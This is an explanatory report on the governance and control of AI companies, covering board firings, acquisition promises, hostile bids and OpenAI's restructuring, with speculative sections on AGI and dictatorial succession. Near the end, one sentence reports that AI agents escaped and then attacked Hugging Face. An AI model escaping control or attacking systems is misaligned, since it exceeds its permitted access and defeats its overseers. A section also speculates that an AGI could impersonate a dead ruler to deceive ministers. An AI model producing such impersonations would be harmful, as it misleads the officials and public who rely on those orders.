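
OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board named Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear within three days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Five days after the firing, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for him to return under a new initial board, which kept only one of the directors who had removed him.

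Nvidia's board met on 11 November to discuss removing Jensen Huang, a person familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times. Outlook India's *After Jensen Huang's Exit, Who Holds The Reins At Nvidia?* (2026) explains that the company's bylaws let a majority of directors, six of 11, dismiss an officer with or without cause. Huang owned 3.6 per cent of the shares and had no extra votes, so he could not have replaced the directors himself, whereas Anthropic's founders could replace some of theirs. According to a company filing, the board accepted his resignation on the 11th. NDTV Profit notes that the announcement on the 12th gave no reason.

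NVIDIA's shares fell by more than 14 per cent early on 12 November and closed 8.2 per cent down. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, described the situation as "business as usual", but at least one important policy changed. According to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Rises 1.8%*, the company had decided by 18 November to stop selling its H200 chips in China. Huang had long argued for access to that market, though pressure from Washington might have forced the same decision under him. NVIDIA also created a board committee on national security and moved its annual pay reviews from March to December, which could help retain engineers.

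The search for a permanent successor had barely started. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Retains Heidrick & Struggles to Lead Permanent CEO Search* (2026) reports that the board had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles by 17 November. Huang said that day that he would be honoured to return if the board asked. Harvey Jones, the new chair, replied that the directors had accepted Huang's resignation unanimously and did not intend to reinstate him.

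The board reinstated Huang six days later, again unanimously. President Trump had publicly urged it to, and Vice-President Vance had made the case to the board over the weekend, according to a source quoted in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). The company said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident Huang posed no security risk. IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* notes that the company didn't name these officials or report what they had told the board.

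"The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC. Huang has denied that Trump pressured the directors, but WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Trump said they were easy to convince once the share price started to drop. Huang also told Congress that he had regularly deleted his messages, including those with Trump, which will make it harder to establish what happened. He said he had not known that Trump had a stake in NVIDIA, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026).

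The shares rose by more than 31 per cent on the day Huang returned, to $165.05, still below their $173.73 close the day before the announcement. The rise is a poor measure of the value investors placed on him, because they also learned that day that the administration saw no security problem and had no evidence of a crime, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 per cent.

Within 15 days the board expressed confidence in Huang, accepted his resignation, ruled out his return and reinstated him. The directors made that last decision without waiting for the findings of their own inquiry, which might have justified a change of mind. They made it after the president had told them what he wanted, although no law gave him a say in the appointment. If an AI company's board dismissed a chief executive for misusing an AGI, a president who found that person useful could try to get them reinstated in the same way.

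NVIDIA still has no succession plan, although Huang is 63 and has now left once without an obvious replacement. He has said he doesn't believe in succession planning. Dan Ye, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that in Huang's place he would not create a successor now, "just to safeguard my position in the company" (quoted in WPXI's *Nvidia faces challenges despite Huang's return*). Dictators avoid naming heirs for the same reason. Unlike a dictator, a chief executive has a board that can insist on a plan, but NVIDIA's board apparently hasn't.

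### Successions in palaces and boardrooms

| | Dictatorship | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the successor | The late ruler's inner circle, sometimes against the constitution | The board, under pressure from investors, staff or the government |
| How fast | Often days for a nominal leader; sometimes years before it is clear who is in charge | Usually an interim chief at once; often months for a permanent one |
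| Whether policy changes | Often, even if the regime survives | Often little at first, though NVIDIA's China sales changed within a week |
| Risk of violence | Low after a natural death, but serious when it occurs | Very low |

Companies have a safer procedure for replacing a leader than dictatorships do, mainly because the loser of a boardroom fight expects to keep his life and his money. After Stalin died, Beria's colleagues thought they might lose both. People that frightened act early and in secret, and each would have a strong reason to seize an AGI before the others did. The company's advantage lasts only while the state keeps order. If control of an AGI company came to mean control of the country, its directors might have as much to fear from one another as Stalin's heirs did.

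### Hiding a death, or outliving one, with AGI

Courtiers have sometimes hidden a ruler's death to gain time. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, when the first emperor of China died on a journey in 210 BC, his chief minister and a palace eunuch kept his death secret until they were back in the capital. They forged a letter in his name ordering his eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne, but the dynasty fell within four years.

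AGI could make it much easier to hide a ruler's death. A system trained on his letters, speeches and decisions could write his orders, answer his ministers' questions and produce convincing video of him. It could also reduce the number of people who needed to see him in person, which matters more because secrets usually get out through witnesses. Karimov's government tried to keep his health secret, yet rumours that he was gravely ill spread weeks before his death. A ruler who already governed mostly by message and out of public view could be dead for some time before outsiders were sure.

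The deception would be harder to keep up inside the ruling circle, where any member who knew could expose or blackmail the others. If the fakes were good enough to fool ministers, rival factions could also use them to issue contradictory orders in the dead leader's name. Operators would then stop trusting his face and voice and rely on his cryptographic key, so whoever had the key would in effect be the new ruler, regardless of what the circle had agreed.

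An AGI might also help a regime survive a ruler's death that was publicly known. It could keep paying the police, watching the opposition and running the ministries while the ruler's associates chose a successor. In personalised dictatorships, this might lower the rate of collapse from 22 per cent towards the 6 per cent for regimes with strong institutions.

But if one of those associates gained sole control of the AGI, he would have little reason to compromise with the others and could get rid of them, as Beria's colleagues feared he would. The dictator's death would then be more dangerous for the ruling circle than such deaths were in the past.

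A simple precaution is to make the leader's authority over the AGI lapse unless several people who don't depend on the leader confirm in person, every week or so, that the leader is alive and able to make decisions. A company's board could do this easily. The rule would need to cover what the AGI does when authority lapses, because switching it off could be disastrous if hospitals and power grids relied on it. The AGI could continue routine work but refuse new orders until the lawful successor took over. A dictator would be unlikely to accept such a rule, because the people responsible for confirming that he was alive could threaten to end his authority by reporting him dead.

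## Acquisitions of AI labs and promises of independence

A founder who sells a company can bargain over what happens next, unlike one who dies suddenly. An AGI could easily change hands through such a sale, and the seller's conditions might be the main limit on what the buyer did with it. Those conditions are hard to enforce because, once the sale closes, the buyer owns the company to which it made the promises.

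### DeepMind under Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Facebook had wanted it too.

According to 9to5Google's summary of Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought DeepMind. The agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. It gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created", so Google had in effect agreed to fund the lab without controlling any AGI it produced.

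This account relies on a person familiar with the deal, and neither company has published the contract or named the board's members. Sebastian Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his book *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That makes the book an unusually direct source on what Hassabis wanted, though Hassabis still works for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has reason to describe the outcome favorably. He himself confirmed a narrower promise, telling The Verge that the sale agreement let DeepMind pursue research into general AI. Google did let it spend years on the game of Go and on protein folding.

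In 2016, while building an app for British hospitals, DeepMind also promised never to link patients' data to Google accounts or products. Two years later Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health team, and the team's independent review panel closed. But the hospitals had their own contracts, so Google needed their consent to take over the work. In 2019 five hospital trusts consented and one, in Yeovil, declined.

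Meanwhile, the founders were negotiating for more autonomy. They thought no single company should control such powerful AI, so their proposals included a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the effort was over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

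DeepMind had little bargaining power. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* notes that Google was covering DeepMind's losses. The losses came to about £477 million in 2019, when Alphabet also wrote off a £1.1 billion debt.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). Hassabis ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, with less independence than he had sought but far more people and computers. He gave up the job in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026) reported. In his memo to staff he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand".

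His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice-president who reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai answers to a board that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, can elect because they hold just over half the votes. If DeepMind built an AGI tomorrow, this chain of command, rather than the ethics board of 2014, would probably control it.

### A test for promises made at a sale

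DeepMind's history suggests asking whether a promise of independence is in a contract, who can sue to enforce it, who controls the money and computers, and when the promise expires.

A company that breaks a public promise may suffer embarrassment or a regulator's fine, but if it breaks a contract, a court can award damages or order it to comply. The contract's wording also matters. If it gives an ethics board control of any AGI but lets the buyer decide when the lab has built AGI, the buyer could keep describing ever more capable models as ordinary products.

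A contract is of little use if nobody independent of the buyer can enforce it. After a full acquisition, the buyer appoints the lab's directors, who are unlikely to sue the parent company. The founders might have the right to sue, but the buyer has paid them and often employs them. Public benefit corporations have the same weakness, because after the sale the buyer may be the only shareholder left who can sue.

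Even an enforceable right may be of little use to a lab without money and computers. If DeepMind's ethics board had legally owned every model, it would still have needed Google's data centres to use one. A lab with several years of prepaid computing and its own bank account could keep operating during a dispute.

A promise with no end date can still lapse in practice if the founder who cared about it leaves, the buyer reorganises the company, or the seats on the body that enforces it stay empty.

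### WhatsApp under Facebook

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion in February 2014, the month after Google's deal. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising. Koum told users that nothing would change for them and that they could still count on seeing no adverts.

Acton later told Forbes that the founders' contract let them collect all their remaining shares at once if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp without their consent. The clause made breaking the promise expensive but didn't forbid it. When Acton left in 2017 and tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring ways to make money. He didn't sue, and gave up about $850 million. Koum announced his departure the next year.

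Facebook began using WhatsApp data for advertising in 2016. The European Commission fined it €110 million in 2017 for telling regulators, during their review of the merger, that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services. The fine was less than one per cent of the purchase price and did not undo the merger. WhatsApp itself began showing adverts in 2025, in a tab separate from private chats.

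The founders' commitment to encryption has lasted longer. Since 2016 WhatsApp has encrypted every message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. Meta, formerly Facebook, could remove the encryption, but it would have to change software on billions of phones, where security researchers might notice. The sellers of an AI lab could likewise ask for technical limits that outsiders can check, such as splitting cryptographic keys so that the buyer can't retrain a model alone.

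### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever and Magnum

When Unilever bought it in 2000, Ben & Jerry's negotiated much stronger terms than either technology company did. The terms are public because co-founder Ben Cohen filed the merger agreement in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes the terms of the agreement, which gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, marketing and the use of the trademark. Unilever could appoint only one director. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't remove one unless a majority of the others asked it to. The memorandum also quotes Unilever's former chief counsel, who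 said of the board's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The foundation, the company's charitable arm, is a party to the current lawsuit, but in describing the terms it quotes the agreement, which the other side also has.

The arrangement worked for about two decades. By the foundation's account, the board stopped a Vermont plant from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. When the board decided in 2021 to end sales in Israeli settlements, Unilever said publicly that it had always recognised the board's right to make such decisions, according to the plaintiffs' complaint in *Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc v Unilever PLC et al* (2025).

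A year later Unilever sold the brand's Israeli rights to a distributor who would continue those sales. The directors sued within days and settled in December 2022. They sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and planned criticism of President Trump. They later accused it of forcing out a sympathetic chief executive. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Unilever denied censoring anyone and said he had resigned voluntarily.

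In March 2024 Unilever announced that it would separate its ice-cream business, which immediately drew attention to the future of Ben & Jerry's, according to van den Hoek's *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025). The Magnum Ice Cream Company became independent in December 2025 and took Ben & Jerry's with it. The new owner soon introduced a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that counted years already served, which forced out three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026 six of the eight board members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever.

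Magnum calls its changes standard corporate governance. A term limit is a normal remedy for a board that chooses its own members, and many public companies regard nine years as long enough. But a limit that applies retroactively also lets an owner remove its critics at once without accusing them of anything. Magnum did also accuse Mittal, calling her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). If that were true, someone needed the power to remove her, but it would have been safer to give that power to the other directors than to the owner.

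The lawsuit has mostly gone badly for the directors. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their claims and part of an eighth. Although the independent directors had wide authority over the mission, he ruled that the agreement gave neither them nor the foundation a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. Food Online (2000) had reported that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense. The ruling implies that this power, if it survives, doesn't belong to the independent directors who brought the case.

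Some payment disputes remain, and former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). Magnum has replaced Unilever, which made the promise, as the main defendant.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and a plan to replace its foundation, which had said earlier in the year that Magnum had stopped funding it. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, but a spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The founders' latest idea, from October, is to move the brand into a plan that gives its employees shares, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Magnum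 would have to agree, but it says the brand isn't for sale. Cohen admits in Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération visant à séparer* that he can only try to create public pressure.

| Promise | In a contract? | Who could sue | Who controlled the money and operations | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ethics board would control any AGI DeepMind built | Reportedly, in an unpublished agreement | Not public | Google | At most seven years in practice, until the autonomy talks ended |
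| WhatsApp would have no adverts | Only through a clause on the founders' shares | The two founders | Facebook | 11 years, though data sharing for adverts began after two |
| An independent board would protect Ben & Jerry's mission | Yes, in detail and with no end date | Not the independent directors on the company's behalf, according to the 2026 ruling | Unilever, then Magnum | About 20 years, before serious conflict |

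Corporate lawyers now ask whether the Ben & Jerry's structure was ever built to last, according to Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026). The structure still deserves some credit. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025 because he thought the brand had lost its independence, but he also wrote, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), that it had spoken out freely for more than 20 years under Unilever. If the most dangerous period for AGI is its first decade, a promise that holds for 20 years might be good enough. However, Unilever had fairly little to gain from breaking its promise early, while the owner of a lab with an AGI would have an enormous amount to gain.

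### What buyers got in three recent deals

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, acquiring the Grok models, xAI's data centres and the social network X, which xAI had absorbed the year before. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so he kept control of the models under their new legal owner. The sale didn't threaten any formal public purpose, because xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. It may matter more for its effect on the US government, which relies on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites. An official who wants to overrule xAI now has to confront a supplier that the government can't easily replace.

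SpaceX later bought Cursor, whose programming tool gives customers a choice of models from several developers. On 28 August OpenAI, a rival of xAI, said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. The purchase gave SpaceX Cursor's staff, software and customer list, but could not guarantee that OpenAI would keep supplying it. Many contracts allow a supplier to leave when a customer gets a new owner. A similar clause could protect a lab's promise of independence by letting an outside company that rents computers to the lab withdraw them if a buyer breaks the terms of the sale. The supplier might also use this right to damage a competitor, which would make control of the lab more arbitrary.

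NVIDIA confirmed on 3 September that it was buying the model-hosting company Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that NVIDIA had promised to keep Hugging Face open. Users are well protected for models they have already downloaded, because common open-source licences are irrevocable and nobody can recall every copy. They have much less protection against changes to the service. NVIDIA could charge for downloads, rank models higher if they suit its own chips, or stop hosting some models. A stronger promise would define openness, name someone outside NVIDIA who could enforce the promise, and bind any later owner. It would also have to stay binding when NVIDIA's leadership changes, as it did when Jensen Huang briefly left in November.

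### Hiring a lab's leaders and licensing its technology

A company can also get most of what it wants from an AI lab without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, and most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, the AI company he had started in 2022. It also reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI later that year for a reported $2.7 billion, and another with the programming start-up Windsurf in 2025 for about $2.4 billion. A rival bought what was left of Windsurf within days.

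Inflection remained a public benefit corporation after its deal with Microsoft, but Microsoft took on none of its obligations. Promises usually bind a company, and deals like this one move the people and the knowledge out of it. A clause that takes effect when someone buys the company may also never apply, because nobody has bought it. If such a deal covered an AGI, the licence could include a copy of the weights, so two companies would hold them instead of one.

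The British competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, although it allowed the deal. Sellers could copy this approach in their contracts by defining a sale to include any deal in which the lab licenses its weights and, say, half its research staff leave. Such a contract could not stop the researchers from resigning, but it could stop the lab from licensing the weights to their new employer.

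People can also leave a large company to regain their independence, though they may still depend on it. Axios reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues are leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean expects it to make some decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. The company will start out relying on Google as an investor and cloud provider.

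### The case for integration

DeepMind might have achieved much less on its own. It needed more computing than a start-up could afford, and Google paid for years of research with no obvious product, including AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and helped win Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel prize in 2024. Google also had to divide its researchers and chips between two large AI groups until it merged them. But even after the merger, Axios reports, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule in August, which some people at the company blamed partly on low morale.

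Integration also makes it clearer who is responsible. If a Google model causes harm, regulators know which company to question, and shareholders and courts know who runs it. Independence from a buyer is worth having only if the independent body is accountable to someone else. The 2014 agreement would reportedly have given control of an AGI to a board whose members the public couldn't name. If the board had behaved badly, voters would have had no obvious way to replace it, and the government might not have known whom to overrule.

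Defenders of integration can add that Hassabis and his colleagues knowingly chose to sell to Google and could have looked for other investors. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) treats as a legend the common story that corporate law forced that company's founders to sell. Defenders can argue that founders who accept a high price and a weak promise of independence can't fairly complain when the buyer gives them no more independence than it promised.

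This argument is weaker for an AGI company than for an ice cream company, because founders can consent to losing control of their company but can't consent for everyone else its AGI would affect. A government that reviews a sale could make the promises a condition of its approval and keep the right to enforce them itself. Officials could then act for the public after the founders had been paid and left, though only for as long as they were willing to use that right.

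## Hostile bids and boardroom contests

The boards of DeepMind, WhatsApp and Ben & Jerry's agreed to their sales, so the sellers could ask for promises. An outsider can also take over a company against its board's wishes. In an ordinary US company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive, so the outsider has to win over the shareholders or persuade a judge.

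### How outsiders take control, and how boards resist

In a tender offer, the bidder bypasses the board by offering to buy shares directly from their owners, usually well above the market price. If it gets a majority, it can elect its own directors. In a proxy fight, the challenger may own few shares but asks the other shareholders to vote for its candidates. A bidder can also sue, usually arguing that the directors have breached their duties by blocking an offer. Many bidders combine all three methods.

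The best-known defence is the poison pill, which makes it very costly to buy more than a set percentage of the company without the board's consent. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder buys 15 of them. The pill lets the owners of the other 85 buy one new share at $5 for each share they own. If they all do so, the company has 185 shares. The bidder's stake falls from 15 per cent to about 8 per cent, and its value from $150 to about $116. Bidders almost never trigger a pill on purpose. Instead, they negotiate with the board, which can cancel the pill, or try to replace the board.

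A staggered board is slow to replace because only some of its directors are elected each year. Airgas had both a staggered board and a poison pill when a rival gas company, Air Products, bid for it in 2010. Shareholders elected Air Products' three candidates to the board, but the three then agreed with the other directors that the offer was too low. A Delaware judge let the pill stand in February 2011, and Air Products gave up its offer of $70 a share. Within five years Airgas agreed to sell itself to another buyer for $143 a share. The case should slightly reassure anyone worried about a hostile bid for an AI company, because directors don't always do what the people who nominated them want.

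Supervoting shares are a stronger defence because they give insiders extra votes. A bidder could buy most of a company's shares and still lose every board election. Anthropic's founders have a similar protection, and the company warned investors in its prospectus that it could make an unwanted tender offer harder, according to UA.News. Governments can also block a bid, as the United States did when Broadcom tried to buy Qualcomm.

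Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, limits what directors may do to defend themselves. Under the *Unocal* ruling of 1985, they must have reasonable grounds to think a bid threatens the company, and their response must be proportionate. They can't make it impossible for shareholders to replace them. Directors may refuse to sell, but under the *Revlon* ruling of 1986, once they decide to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price they can reasonably get and can't favour a friendlier buyer who would pay less.

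*Revlon* would be a bad rule for choosing who holds an AGI, because the directors of an ordinary company couldn't accept a lower cash offer from a buyer they thought would run the AGI more safely. Directors of a public benefit corporation probably have more freedom, but Delaware's courts have barely tested how much.

### Twitter had the defences and still sold

Twitter had a staggered board when Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for it on 14 April 2022. He already owned about 9 per cent. The next day the board adopted a poison pill that would take effect if he passed 15 per cent. Ten days later, it agreed to sell him the company for $44 billion. The pill forced Musk to deal with the directors, but it didn't give them a better alternative to his offer. He had lined up the money, no rival bidder had appeared, and his price was 38 per cent above the market price before he disclosed his stake.

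The contract that Musk and Twitter's board negotiated turned out to matter more than the poison pill the board had adopted to keep him out. On 13 May Musk posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold", and Twitter's shares fell 9.7 per cent that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). In July he tried to withdraw, and the board sued in Delaware to make him buy. He gave in shortly before the trial and completed the purchase in October at the original price. He dismissed the chief executive at once, dissolved the board, and cut about half the staff within roughly a week.

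Legal control decided this contest, and practical control followed within days. Many employees disliked the new owner, but no other company was offering to hire them all and run the same service. The court was an effective check on Musk's attempt to back out, but it protected the price shareholders would receive, not the people who used Twitter. Musk became the company's sole controller, and his control was both entrenched and capricious because no shareholder could vote him out and he could change policies overnight.

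Later penalties have not changed who controls Twitter. In March 2026 a jury found that Musk had misled shareholders during the takeover. Their lawyer puts the possible damages at $2.6 billion, and in November Musk asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict. In May he agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle a separate complaint that he had disclosed his first stake too late. Regulators said the delay had saved him at least $150 million. If someone took over an AGI company by misleading its shareholders, a fine four years later would do little for other people affected by the change of control.

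### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, so nobody could take it over by buying shares. Its 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In early 2018, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), co-founder Elon Musk proposed taking control either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. His fellow co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year.

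By November 2023 OpenAI's board had shrunk to six: the co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The directors had been unable to agree on new members, and Altman had reportedly tried to get rid of Toner. With so few directors, one vote could decide who ran the company, and Sutskever's gave the outsiders the four they needed to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

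The board had a very strong legal position. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the for-profit subsidiary but had little say over who sat on the board, according to Bloomberg Law. Sherwood News reports that Microsoft learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did. Fortune (2023) reports that even Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, pushed to rehire both men before the board replaced her.

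But nearly all the staff, more than 700 people, threatened to leave, and the threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Microsoft had the data centres that ran OpenAI's models and a licence to use the technology, so the staff could have continued their work there. Without the offer, they would have had to find separate jobs and start again without the models. The staff also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed. Even Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The directors could have kept their seats, but OpenAI might have lost most of its staff.

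Control of staff, money and computers therefore beat legal control within five days. Whether the outcome was good is less clear. The directors never gave the staff a detailed reason for the dismissal, so it looked capricious to many. A law firm later concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024. But a board with excellent reasons that it couldn't make public, such as evidence of a dangerous model, might have lost in the same way. Later directors also learned from the episode how serious the consequences of dismissing him could be.

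If AI did most of OpenAI's work, a contest like this one would turn on who could still log in to the computers.

### Musk's offer for a charity

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion in cash for the nonprofit's assets, which included its control of the business. The group included Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital and a fund belonging to the Hollywood agent Ari Emanuel, according to Fortune (2025). Musk said he would withdraw if OpenAI kept the charity's mission and stopped the conversion.

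OpenAI's board unanimously rejected Musk's bid four days later. TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company* reports that the board questioned whether an offer "subject to numerous conditions" was genuine. Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer* reports that the board's lawyer added that it was not up to a competitor to decide what was best for OpenAI's mission. Musk by then owned xAI, a rival, so he had an interest in buying or at least disrupting OpenAI.

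The directors of an ordinary company can refuse a high price, but their shareholders can replace them for doing so. A charity has no shareholders for a bidder to pay or persuade. Its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, and they may conclude that keeping control would serve that purpose better than any sum of money.

OpenAI's directors couldn't ignore the amount offered, however. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), Delaware courts hold nonprofit directors to the same standards of care as company directors, which include informing themselves before a major decision. OpenAI's board was about to give up the charity's control in return for shares in the new company. If it accepted too little, it would in effect be giving charitable property to investors and employees. A large outside offer, even a hostile one, was evidence of what that property was worth.

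The nonprofit's stake under OpenAI's plan was reportedly worth about $30 billion in January 2025, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of the company's critics. Musk offered more than three times as much. The nonprofit eventually received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years.

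Much of the increase came from OpenAI's growth. At the $340 billion valuation that investors were discussing in early 2025, the reported stake equalled about 9 per cent of the company and Musk's offer about 29 per cent. The nonprofit's final share was slightly below that 29 per cent, but the nonprofit also kept the right to appoint the directors, which Musk would have taken. His bid probably made a very low valuation harder to defend, though Delaware had hired its own financial adviser and might have demanded more anyway.

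The board's legal control was enough to defeat Musk's bid, because he had no shareholders to approach and no election to contest. The refusal kept two leading AI developers from coming under one man, which is a benefit if rivals are to restrain one another. But the same rules would have protected a reckless board from a responsible bidder. In that sense the directors were entrenched, and only the states' attorneys general, their chief legal officers, had the standing and means to challenge them.

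### What Delaware and California demanded

OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Under pressure from both states, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. It completed a different recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new public benefit corporation through special Class N stock.

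| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation's board | None from shareholders |
| Removing a director | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders | Other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in 12 months |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors | The Foundation can replace those directors |
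| Halting a model's release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | It must concern safety or security |
| Selling the company | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents |
| Giving up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board | Notice to California if control would change |

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The chair of the safety committee can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

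Investors can therefore remove a director but can't choose the replacement. Even removal would have been difficult at first. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the shares, and everyone else apart from the Foundation held about 47 per cent. If all shares had equal votes, the other investors would have needed Microsoft's support to reach two-thirds against the Foundation's wishes.

An expert witness for Musk revealed at a 2026 trial that dismissing OpenAI's chief executive now takes a two-thirds vote, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Nine people now sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's board, and Altman is the only employee among them. If those nine make up the whole company board, dismissing him takes six of the other eight votes, so three directors can block it.

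The Foundation could get around those three by replacing them. But only two of its 11 directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board, as the critics' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, replacing the three would take six votes, at least four of them from people who also direct the company. Altman is harder to remove than in 2023, but still much easier to remove than a founder with supervoting shares.

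The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence against his view. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this as encouraging but could not establish when or why the committee acted. It found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, or that anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

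The recapitalisation also removed an older safeguard. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI it built, and Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, but neither restriction still applies. The Foundation can choose the directors and stop a release, but it has no separate right to decide what an AGI is for. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025), so it will depend on a large shareholder for much of its computing.

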